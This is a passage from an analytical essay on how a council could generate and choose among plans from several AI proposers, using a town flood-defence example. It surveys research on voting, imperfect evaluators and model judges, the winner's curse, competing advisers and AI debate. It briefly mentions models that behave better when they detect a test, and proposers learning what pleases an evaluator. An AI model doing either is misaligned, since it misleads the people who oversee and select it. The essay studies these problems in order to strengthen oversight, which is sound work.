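The simplest rule is to have each proposer finish a draft before it sees any others. Human groups do this in the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas alone and then discuss them. Chen and colleagues tested a version of it and concluded that it makes proposals more varied, but their results are mixed. With GPT-5.1, private first drafts scored 2.53, ordinary discussion scored 1.66, and another format in which every agent saw everything scored 2.82. With DeepSeek-V3 and senior personas, private drafts scored lower than the fully visible format on all 20 topics.

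The formats differed in other ways, including when the leader spoke, so the private drafts may not have caused the difference. Copies of one model working alone may also start from the same typical idea in every session. Each group still merged its drafts into one proposal, which a council can avoid by keeping every draft as a separate plan.

Private drafting also has drawbacks. Four proposers may all write up a sea wall without knowing the others have too. They can't correct errors in each other's tide records, and it may not occur to any of them to combine a wetland with a lower wall behind it.

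Delayed sharing recovers some of this, because proposers can correct and combine plans after the council has stored the drafts. It takes longer, and the revised plans may still converge. Sharing only some of the plans seems to reduce convergence only modestly. When Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each copy of Qwen two peers instead of nine, the rate at which copies adopted the most common answer fell from 73% to 69% on arithmetic and from 86% to 77% on the exam questions. Partial sharing can also hide a useful correction. If one of nine peers has spotted a mistake, a proposer that sees two of them at random will miss the correction 78% of the time.

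The council could instead share facts but not plans. Each proposer would then get the current tide record without learning that three others had recommended a wall. But if the record is wrong, every plan will contain the same error.

Anonymizing the plans, which Choi, Zhu and Li have also proposed for debates between models, should reduce deference to a proposer with an impressive title. But proposers can still see how many peers agree, and the size of the majority strongly affected whether copies of GPT-4o switched answers. Showing each distinct plan only once would hide those numbers. Both measures discard useful information, since a proposer with a good record on drainage deserves more attention on drainage, and agreement between independent proposers is evidence for a plan. Hiding the proposers' stated confidence loses less information. After debating the arithmetic problems, copies of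 Qwen stated an average confidence of 98%, but only 56% of their answers were right.

Telling proposers to think independently discourages helpful switches as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction in the 20% of cases where a copy seemed most likely to follow its peers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

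A minority report keeps a rejected plan and the reasons for it on record after the group has agreed on another. None of these experiments tested minority reports with language models, but their results suggest how often such reports would be right. Among the copies of GPT-4o that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone but had no peer who shared it, 98 were right and at least 178 were wrong, so their minority reports would have been right about a third of the time at best. That is often enough to be useful if a program can check the reports, but a council that has to read each one would spend most of its effort on bad plans.

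For the flood plans, the council could keep the four private drafts, let the proposers comment on each other's work, and add any revised plans to the set. Discussion then can't reduce coverage, because every draft is still available. But the evaluator may have to choose among eight plans instead of four, and some of the eight may be nearly identical.

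## Picking the best proposal with an imperfect evaluator

A larger set of plans is more likely to contain a good one, but the council still has to find it. If the evaluator makes mistakes, the chosen plan can stop improving, or get worse, as the set grows.

### Why a vote stops improving

The simplest way to choose is to take the most common answer. Suppose that a model, when asked for the highest tide, gives the right figure 35% of the time, one particular wrong figure 40% of the time, and other figures the rest of the time. Ten runs will include the right figure nearly 99% of the time. But with more runs, each answer's share gets closer to these percentages, so the wrong figure is more likely to be the most common. The most common answer is right 35% of the time with one run, about 28% with a hundred and about 3% with a thousand.

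With more runs, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. The right answer can win without a majority. In data they analysed from a small Llama model, the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 runs, although the model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its runs. On many of the other problems, the wrong answers varied enough that the right one was still the most common.

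Other studies found similar gaps. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed votes by a larger Llama model. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained a model to score the attempts and summed the scores of attempts with the same answer. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had another model, GLM-5.2, judge each attempt at command-line tasks.

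| Task and proposer | Tries | One try right | Chosen answer right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | up to 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% |
| Geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 24% | 38% | 69% |
| Command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 42% | 65% | 85% |
| Harder command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 22% | 44% | 56% |

In the geometry test, going from 8 tries to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by only 0.1 points. Most of the loss came from problems where the right answer was rare. When the right answer appeared once among the 16 attempts, the method chose it 5% of the time, compared with 76% when it appeared at least three times. Taking the single highest-scoring attempt worked better for right answers that appeared once (15%) and worse for those that appeared at least three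 times (68%). When a council asks for varied plans, a good plan may well appear only once, and counting repeats would work against it.

### What each kind of evaluator can certify

| Evaluator | What a good result shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | The plan meets every written condition | The conditions may not describe the real town |
| Simulator | The plan works in the simulated storms | The simulation may leave out the storm that matters |
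| Test suite | The program gives the right output on the tests | Any case the tests don't cover |
| Learned scorer | The plan resembles plans that earned good marks | Unusual plans, good or bad |
| Model judge | A language model finds the plan convincing | Errors the judge would make itself |
| People | They want this outcome, or an expert has checked a part | Anything they can't verify by reading |

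Passing a test suite can be weaker evidence of correctness when the proposer is stronger. Iyengar compared a standard set of programming tests with a more thorough version. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost consistently with accuracy, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A council that upgrades its proposers should therefore measure its evaluator's reliability again.

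A learned scorer is a model trained to predict whether an answer is right or how well people would rate it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on a number puzzle. When the samples included both right and wrong answers, the scorer picked a wrong one 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for voting. But a scorer that works well on one task may not work well on another. In Iyengar's tests, a combined scorer picked the right answer to 86% to 93% of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for model judges. On hard science questions it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge.

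Model judges vary widely too. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its own 32 attempts at one command-line task as successful, although only one was. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful one. A judge can also get good results without comparing the candidates well. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that a judge that beats the vote may just be better at answering the question than the proposers, in which case the council might do as well to ask the judge for a plan. On that study's video questions, weak judges also favoured answers based on their position in the list. Judges are also biased towards models like themselves.

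Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine 195 geometry derivations that ended in the right number, without telling it which answers were right. It found only 12 properly supported. A human reviewer agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but about 12% of the rejections concerned facts that the problem text left unclear, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict. A flood plan can likewise reach a plausible total cost through two errors that cancel, and the errors may stop cancelling when the design changes.

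None of these studies measured how well people choose among competing plans. Residents are the best judges of whether they would accept losing the beach, but they can't tell whether a plan's tide height is right just by reading a well-written page. A council could have programs check the arithmetic and engineers check the ground conditions, and spend its own time on what the town wants.

### Panels of judges

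Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models pick the better of two responses. One panel had ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

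A higher effective number of judges doesn't guarantee better choices. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Low correlation can also mislead. When the researchers reversed the answer key on pairs where a group of judges shared a bias, the votes became less correlated and the panel seemed more independent, but its majority became less reliable. They also designed two rules that allow for shared errors, but neither beat a plain majority on eight sets of factual claims.

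Collecting more verdicts can let through a larger share of bad answers. Iyengar compared the verdict of one judge, drawn at random from eight, with the majority verdict of nine such draws.

| Mathematics answers | One judge accepts | Majority of nine accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong | 50.7% | 53.4% |

The majority accepted 2.6% more right answers than the single judge, but 5.2% more wrong ones. This happened because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Overall success barely changed despite the extra calls. On the science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidates. Extra judging improves the accepted set only if it raises acceptance of good plans by a larger factor than acceptance of bad ones.

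### How many plans an evaluator can handle

Iyengar gives a formula for an evaluator that accepts or rejects each plan, where the council then picks at random among the accepted ones. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is good, *t* the chance that the evaluator accepts a good plan, and *f* the chance that it accepts a bad one. The evaluator accepts any given plan with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). With *n* independent plans, the council ends up with a good one with probability

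(*tp*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ].

The term in square brackets is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one plan, and it approaches 1 as plans are added. The fraction *tp*/*s* is the share of accepted plans that are good, and adding plans doesn't change it. The example below assumes that 30% of plans are good and that the evaluator accepts 90% of those.

| Plans | Coverage | Success if it accepts 20% of bad plans | Success if it accepts 2% of bad plans |
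|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 92% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 66% | 95% |

With the weaker evaluator, plans beyond the fifth add little. The limit on the success rate is much lower for hard tasks, because most of the plans the evaluator accepts are bad. If only 5% of plans are good, the evaluator that accepts 20% of bad ones can't raise the success rate above 19%, however many plans are proposed.

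Adding plans can also lower the success rate if the council picks the highest-scoring plan and some bad plan scores higher than any good one. If one plan in a hundred has a flaw that earns it the top score, the chance that a set contains such a plan rises from 4% with four plans to 63% with a hundred.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of evaluator errors by reversing some of a perfect checker's verdicts. A small model answered each school mathematics question 32 times. The chosen answer was right 77% of the time with the perfect checker, 53% with 10% of its verdicts reversed, and 29% with 30% reversed. A majority vote, which needs no checker, was right 46% of the time. A checker that looked only at the answer's format did no better than picking at random.

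### Dividing effort between writing and checking

A council with a fixed budget must divide it between generating more plans and checking them. Iyengar proposes running a small pilot on tasks with known answers. The pilot shows how often each proposer succeeds, which evaluator errors recur and which tasks no proposer solves. Software then uses these results to predict how well each possible division of the budget would work.

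On tasks outside the pilot, one version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best split in every setting, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on mathematics because a small budget didn't cover even one of its answers. Spending the most on judges was never best. However, another version of the method lost 2.4 points on software repairs, the data came from older models, and some of the evaluators were simulated.

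For the software repairs, the right amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt, rejecting repairs that a model judge rated below 50% lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and there were no others to replace them. The planning software chose no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

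Checking can also stop early or concentrate on one part of a plan. In a simulation using programming tasks, stopping at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) treats checking as a repeated choice of which candidate to check next and which of its attributes to inspect. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) checked selected intermediate steps of mathematics solutions. It got 51.8% right with 54 checks per problem, compared with 45.0% with 64 checks when it didn't select steps. The council might compare every plan's tide height with the current record, which is cheap, and pay for a soil survey only for plans that pass.

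### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose eight plans have true qualities with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. An evaluator scores each plan with a random error that averages zero, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1/0.5, or 14.2 points, because they include the errors as well as the real differences between plans.

The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 20 points better than the average plan. Only 25% of the variation in scores comes from quality (the squared correlation is 0.25), so the winner is really about 5 points better. A perfect evaluator would have found a plan about 10 points better than average.

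The errors cancel across all eight plans, but not for the winner, because a plan with a lucky score is more likely to win. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement as

(1 − *r*²) × *σ* × *m*ₙ,

where *r* is the correlation between score and quality, *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *m*ₙ is the expected highest of *n* standard normal draws. It grows with the number of plans.

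| Plans | Winner's apparent lead over the average plan | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 36 | 9 | 27 |

Adding more plans still improves the winner's real quality here, but for each point of improvement, the winner's score overstates that quality by three more points. A council that sets its budget by the winner's score would do worse with a hundred plans than with eight, even though it had chosen a better plan.

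If the council knows how reliable its evaluator is, it can multiply the apparent lead by *r*². This corrects the forecast without changing which plan wins. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes a similar point about language model rankings, where correcting the winner's score doesn't separate near ties. In its example, two models have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, and on a test of 500 tasks the better one scores higher only about 56% of the time.

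The other remedy is to evaluate the finalist again with a method whose errors are unrelated to those in the first score. Any luck in the first score won't carry over, so the new score will average 5 points above the mean, not 20. A single new score from an equally noisy evaluator would still typically be off by about 12 points, and averaging four such scores would halve that error. The council must leave the first score out of the average, and it shouldn't re-score several finalists and report the highest result, because that selects for luck again.

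Hu and Tang measured how much the final score overstates accuracy in systems where a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a set of questions. When the systems reused the same 16 questions, the overstatement was 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points. Testing on 64 questions that had not been used to choose the rewrite removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Using fresh questions did not necessarily improve the choice itself. When a rewrite had to win on half of the questions and then again on the other half, the final instructions were no better, perhaps because each half was so small.

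A second evaluation won't help if it repeats the first one's mistake. If both use the outdated tide record, both will overrate the wall. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this can happen even when analysts test their model on separate data. In its example, the model predicts nearly the best possible result for an option that achieves nothing. The model is accurate on ordinary cases but wrong about the extreme option that looks best. For the council, the extreme option could be a wetland far larger than any in the records.

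### How little a choice reveals

A critic of Drexler's open-agency essay argued that generating diverse plans and choosing among them provides little of the proposal's value. Choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about what the decision-maker wants, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is 2 bits for four plans and about 32 bits for four billion. A detailed plan contains many thousands of bits, so the proposers determine nearly all of it.

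The arithmetic is right, but the true figure is often lower. If everyone knew beforehand that the council had an 85% chance of choosing the wetland and a 5% chance for each of the other three plans, its choice would convey only about 0.85 bits on average.

One reply is that the council's goals have already shaped the plans. The council can convey far more about what it wants in a page of instructions about the budget, the hospital and the beach than by choosing among four plans, and Drexler's proposers start from such a prompt. But this answers the objection only for goals the council thought to write down. If the prompt leaves out the beach and all four plans destroy it, the council can't save it by choosing among them.

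Drexler's defenders can also argue that rejecting a plan is valuable however few bits it conveys. Adding a "none of these" option to four plans raises the maximum information in the council's choice only from 2 bits to about 2.3, but it could save the town from spending 90 million on a wall that won't hold. The number of bits measures what the proposers learn about the council, not what the decision is worth. Still, a rejection without reasons gives the proposers almost no guidance on what to try next, and it protects the town only if the evaluator can recognise a bad plan.

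The critic's own suggestion was repeated feedback. The council would have to read 1,024 plans to convey 10 bits in one choice. Ten rounds of choosing between two new plans can convey as much with only 20 plans, if each choice is hard to predict. A written comment such as "keep the wetland but leave the beach open" conveys even more. Repeated feedback is the most convincing reply, although it means the council is developing a plan rather than choosing one. It also gives the proposers repeated chances to learn what pleases the evaluator.

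The objection shows that a council shouldn't rely on its choice to explain what it wants, but the choice may still be important.

### Merging plans

The selected plan can't be better than the best one in the set. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) argues that a stronger evaluator can get closer to that limit, but only new candidates can raise it. The paper proposes using the faults an evaluator finds to write better candidates. A council can also create a new candidate by combining parts of several plans, such as a wetland from one and a sea wall from another.

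Merging works best when the parts have little to do with each other. The council could take the evacuation route from one plan and the drainage from another if they use different streets and different crews. Otherwise, a merged plan can fail for reasons that none of its sources had:

- **The parts compete for something.** Two plans may each fit the budget or need the town's only truck at noon, but the merged plan can't have both.
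- **One part undoes what another needs.** A marsh needs the tide to reach it, and a wall on its seaward side would keep the tide out.
- **The parts rest on different assumptions.** One plan may have sized its pumps for streets that another plan clears of houses.
- **The benefits overlap.** The wall avoids 80% of the damage and the wetland 45%, which can't add up to 125%. If the wetland prevented 45% of the damage that got past the wall, the two together would avoid 89%, so the wetland's 40 million would buy only 9 more points.

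The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of parts combined. Six parts from six different plans form 15 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 95% chance of being compatible, all of them are compatible only 46% of the time. Each proposer had at least some reason to make the parts of its own plan fit together.

The scores of the source plans don't carry over to the merged one, so the evaluator has to check it as a new proposal, starting with where the parts meet. For the wall and the wetland, the evaluator should ask where the tide will go before adding up the costs. The council should also keep the original plans in the set, since one of them may be the best choice if the merged plan fails.

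## When competition makes proposers more informative

An evaluator can look only for the flaws it knows about. The proposer of the sea wall may know that seawater can get behind the wall through the storm drains, but it has a reason not to mention this if it wants the council to build the wall. The proposer of the wetland has a reason to point it out. The argument for making proposers compete is that if one would hide a flaw, another gains by revealing it. Economists have studied this argument since the 1980s, mostly with companies, lawyers and lobbyists in mind, and have found that it holds only under fairly specific conditions.

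### What a sceptical council can learn without a rival

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who can leave things out but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify their evidence. If the decision-maker is well informed and sceptical enough, competition between advisers may be unnecessary.

Suppose only the wall's proposer has seen a survey of how long the wall will last, and the result is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 years. A proposer with a result of 80 will show it to the council, so silence means 60 years at most. If the council took silence to mean 40 years, the average of the remaining results, a proposer with a result of 60 would do better to show it. The same reasoning then applies to 40, so a council that follows it through will treat silence as 20 years, and the proposer gains nothing by hiding any result.

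The council can reason this way only if it knows that the survey exists and which way the proposer leans. If it has never heard of drain valves, it won't notice that a plan omits them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect an uninformed decision-maker, but that it can replace knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise one version of this condition in *Competition in Persuasion*, which is that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known. The wetland's proposer wants the council to know about the drains. But if all four plans depend on a government grant that the town may not get, perhaps no proposer wants to say so.

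### Advisers who lean the same way

Often the council can't verify what an adviser tells it. Suppose the right height for the wall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 metres, and an engineer who knows the right height always wants half a metre more. If the council believed the engineer's figure, the engineer would add half a metre, and if the council subtracted half a metre to correct for this, the engineer would add a whole metre. In the standard model of such conversations, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the council can learn at most whether the right height is above or below 1 metre. It then builds a wall of 0.5 or 2.5 metres. The engineer has no reason to misreport which side of 1 metre the right height is on, because when it is exactly 1 metre, the engineer wants 1.5 and is equally unhappy with either wall.

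Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, asked whether a second expert helps when the decision-maker consults the two in turn. The second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the decision-maker doesn't learn the full truth unless the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate. A second engineer who also wants a higher wall would add nothing, but a resident who wants to keep the sea view would help. The result concerns only bias, so averaging the two engineers' figures could still be worthwhile if they also made independent measurement errors.

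Later work complicates the advice to pick opponents. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite Marco Battaglini's 2002 finding that when a decision has several dimensions, as most plans do, there is usually an equilibrium in which two biased advisers reveal everything. They also cite a 2013 paper by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, which found that two advisers with the same extreme preference can be better than two opposed ones when the decision-maker doesn't know whether either adviser has any evidence.

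### Paying for opposed causes

The models so far assume that advisers already have their information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies advisers who must work to find it, for an employer who can't see how hard they work and can tie their pay only to the final decision. It concludes that two advocates for opposed causes are better than one neutral investigator, because they either find more information or cost less to employ.

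The reason is that evidence for one side can cancel evidence for the other. Suppose the council will raise the old sea wall if it sees evidence only for raising it, lower it if it sees evidence only for lowering it, and otherwise leave it alone. Each search costs the searcher 1 and finds evidence 40% of the time. A neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the council changes the wall earns it 40% of the time after one search and 48% of the time after both. Because the second search adds 8 points, the investigator needs a bonus of at least 12.5 to do it, which brings the expected pay to at least 6. An advocate for raising the wall earns a bonus 24% of the time by searching, if the other advocate also searches, and never without searching. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough for each advocate, and together they expect to receive 2, which just covers their costs. If searches succeeded half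 the time or more, no bonus of this kind would get the investigator to do both searches.

An operator of AI proposers can log every search and calculation, so hidden effort may be less of a problem than with consultants. Part of an advocacy system's advantage can also come simply from having two searchers. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that in a 1998 model by Hyun Song Shin, in which advocacy does better, the advocates get two independent pieces of evidence and the neutral investigator gets only one.

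### When rivals would rather stay silent

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's own example, competition reduces what people learn. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half the customers always buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can run a test that shows every customer whether its drug will work for them. The table gives each company's share of all customers.

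| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

A and B each sell more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither runs the test. Both would sell more if both ran it, so they would have told customers more if they had colluded instead of competing.

If each company can also test its competitor's drug, each then gains by exposing the other's failures, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition called Blackwell-connectedness, which holds when each adviser can on its own bring about any more informative outcome that the group could reach, whatever the other advisers are doing. Competition is guaranteed to give the decision-maker at least as much information as collusion, regardless of the advisers' preferences, if and only if this condition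 holds. A council that wants competition to make proposers more informative should therefore give them all the same tide records, site surveys and simulator, and let each one test the other plans.

Their result also assumes that producing information takes no resources. If checking a plan takes many, each proposer may leave the work to the others. The result assumes that advisers act at the same time, since an adviser who goes first may withhold information to avoid provoking a rival into revealing more. It also assumes that no adviser can bury the others' evidence under useless material, which a language model can produce in any quantity.

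The advisers might also bargain over what the decision-maker will learn, as in a model by Aköz and Samsonov (2025). Opposition parties, for example, might coordinate their campaigns to avoid attacking each other. In this model, opposed interests protect the decision-maker only if the bargaining breaks down. Still, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory test in which two people competing to persuade a third revealed more in total than one person did, even though they spoke in turn.

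### One user and several misaligned models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts the user doesn't fully know. Several AI advisers know more, but each has its own aims, which may differ a lot from the user's. The developers commit to a policy for each adviser, a rule for how it will respond to anything the user might write. The user knows these policies, talks to the advisers and then acts.

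Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user, from 0 to 1, of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to adviser *i*. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action and every state.

The weights *w*ᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and *c* is any constant. The set of all such mixes is the convex hull of the advisers' aims. No single adviser's aims have to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

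The motivating example is a doctor who consults medical models, each with an objective that includes patients' health but also favours one maker's drug. In the invented figures below, each model adds 0.3 to the value of the drug it favours.

| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Average of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
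| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drug C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Every adviser prefers its own maker's drug, but the average of their payoffs is 0.1 above the patient's benefit in every row. Setting *c* to −0.1 makes the match perfect, so ε is zero. Suppose the doctor would prescribe drug A unless somebody mentions a trial in which drug B did better. Adviser A has no reason to mention it. If the doctor switches, adviser B gains 0.4 and adviser C gains 0.1, so at least one of them will mention the trial.

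### Three guarantees

The theorems describe Nash equilibria, in which no adviser can do better by changing only its own policy. Collina and colleagues compare the user's result with what the user would get from one perfectly aligned adviser.

If a weighted mix of the advisers' aims is within ε of the user's own aims, and a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium with the misaligned advisers, the user does at most 2ε worse than with the aligned one. This is because if any one adviser switched to the fully helpful policy, the user would take the same best action, whichever adviser it was. In equilibrium no adviser gains from switching, so the weighted mix of their aims doesn't gain either. Since the mix is within ε of the user's aims both before and after the switch, the user would gain at most 2ε from it.

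Another theorem covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports current beliefs in every round and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. It requires the user's and the advisers' information to overlap, meaning that knowing one makes the other less valuable. By the theorem's formulas, about 120 trillion rounds of conversation would be needed in the worst case to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the user's estimates for four possible actions are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

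The remaining theorem needs neither of these assumptions about information. The user tests all the advisers, picks the one that gives the best results, and consults only that one. In equilibrium, the user again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, because otherwise some rival would gain by offering the fully helpful policy and being chosen instead. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion for users who pick one adviser in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*. Instead of the weighted mix, they assumed that the advisers are slightly unsure of each other's preferences and, as Collina and colleagues describe it, that any of them might turn out to be fully aligned.

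The guarantees depend on the advisers taking each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, and a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which leaves the judge indifferent between the two verdicts and willing to acquit. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as if they convicted everyone. In an equilibrium where the lawyers respond to each other, the judge is always right.

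### How often a good mix exists

Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixes can be found. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that represented the user and under 100 rewordings of it that represented imperfect advisers. They also used 100 prompts to predict people's average ratings of films. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on the ethical scenarios and 71% to 75% lower on the films. A plain average did much worse, and on the films it was worse than the best single adviser. In a third test, mixes of nine language models' survey answers matched individual Americans' opinions more closely than any one model did.

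These tests measured average error, but the theorems require the mix to be close for every action in every state. A mix that fits 1,000 everyday scenarios could still be far off in an unusual but important one. Also, the advisers in the first two tests were all the same model with different prompts.

The researchers then computed equilibria for small tables of preferences with up to six advisers, in the version where the user picks one adviser. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's outcome. The computations didn't use language models, so they check the mathematics but don't show how real models would behave.

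### A preference that every adviser shares

Mixing can't cancel a preference that all the advisers have and the user lacks. Suppose physiotherapy would give the patient a benefit of 0.65, more than any of the drugs would, but all three advisers add another 0.1 to the value of every drug.

| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Average of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
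| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Physiotherapy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Every adviser now prefers drug B to physiotherapy, so none gains by mentioning physiotherapy. Adding a fourth drug maker's model with the same preference wouldn't help. With equal weights, the mix differs from the patient's benefit by at least 0.1 somewhere, so the theorems allow a loss of up to 0.2. Without the shared preference, advisers A and C would have preferred physiotherapy to a rival's drug and might well have mentioned it.

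The same thing could happen with the flood plans if proposers were rewarded only when the council built something. None would gain by advising the town to wait a year for a better survey.

Collina and colleagues suggest that a good mix could also arise by accident. If every developer aims for the user's preferences and misses at random, the average of many models will be close to those preferences. By their formula, with four plans and 100 possible states of the world, 485 models are enough to make it 95% certain that the average is within 0.1 of them. Fewer might be enough. However, the misses have to be independent, and models from different developers share many of their errors and some of their undesirable tendencies.

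### Fixed policies and capable users

The theory assumes that advisers commit to a policy before the conversation starts. This fits a model whose weights stay fixed after release, which is how Collina and colleagues justify it. It fits less well if a developer updates the model every few weeks, or if the adviser remembers earlier conversations and adjusts to what worked, because the policy can then change. A model that behaves better when it detects a test also breaks the assumption, because the user gets a different policy from the one the model was selected for.

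In the version with several advisers, the user must also know how each one tends to slant its answers and draw the right conclusion from their combined answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. Picking one adviser after a trial is easier, but the user still needs enough trial cases with known outcomes, and few councils have them.

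### Debate before a less informed judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a simpler contest for AI systems. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. The researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because a false claim gives the opponent something to refute. This contest is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser.

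In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a short argument for each of two answers didn't help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges, in which debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't and show the judge quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. Advisers who misled the judge often did so by obscuring the relevant evidence.

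Two larger studies followed in 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images, with language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with no help at all, debate clearly improved accuracy only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

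In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied disputed claims about Covid-19 instead of stories. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged the claims about ten percentage points more accurately than people who heard one adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics.

In most of these comparisons, the researchers randomly assigned the single adviser a side, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A council's adviser would presumably be right more often than that. If it were right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would also be right 90% of the time, compared with the 84% and 88% that judges reached after debates. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, and judges still accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. That result is better evidence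 for debate, although the judges were models.

### Debating plans without an answer key

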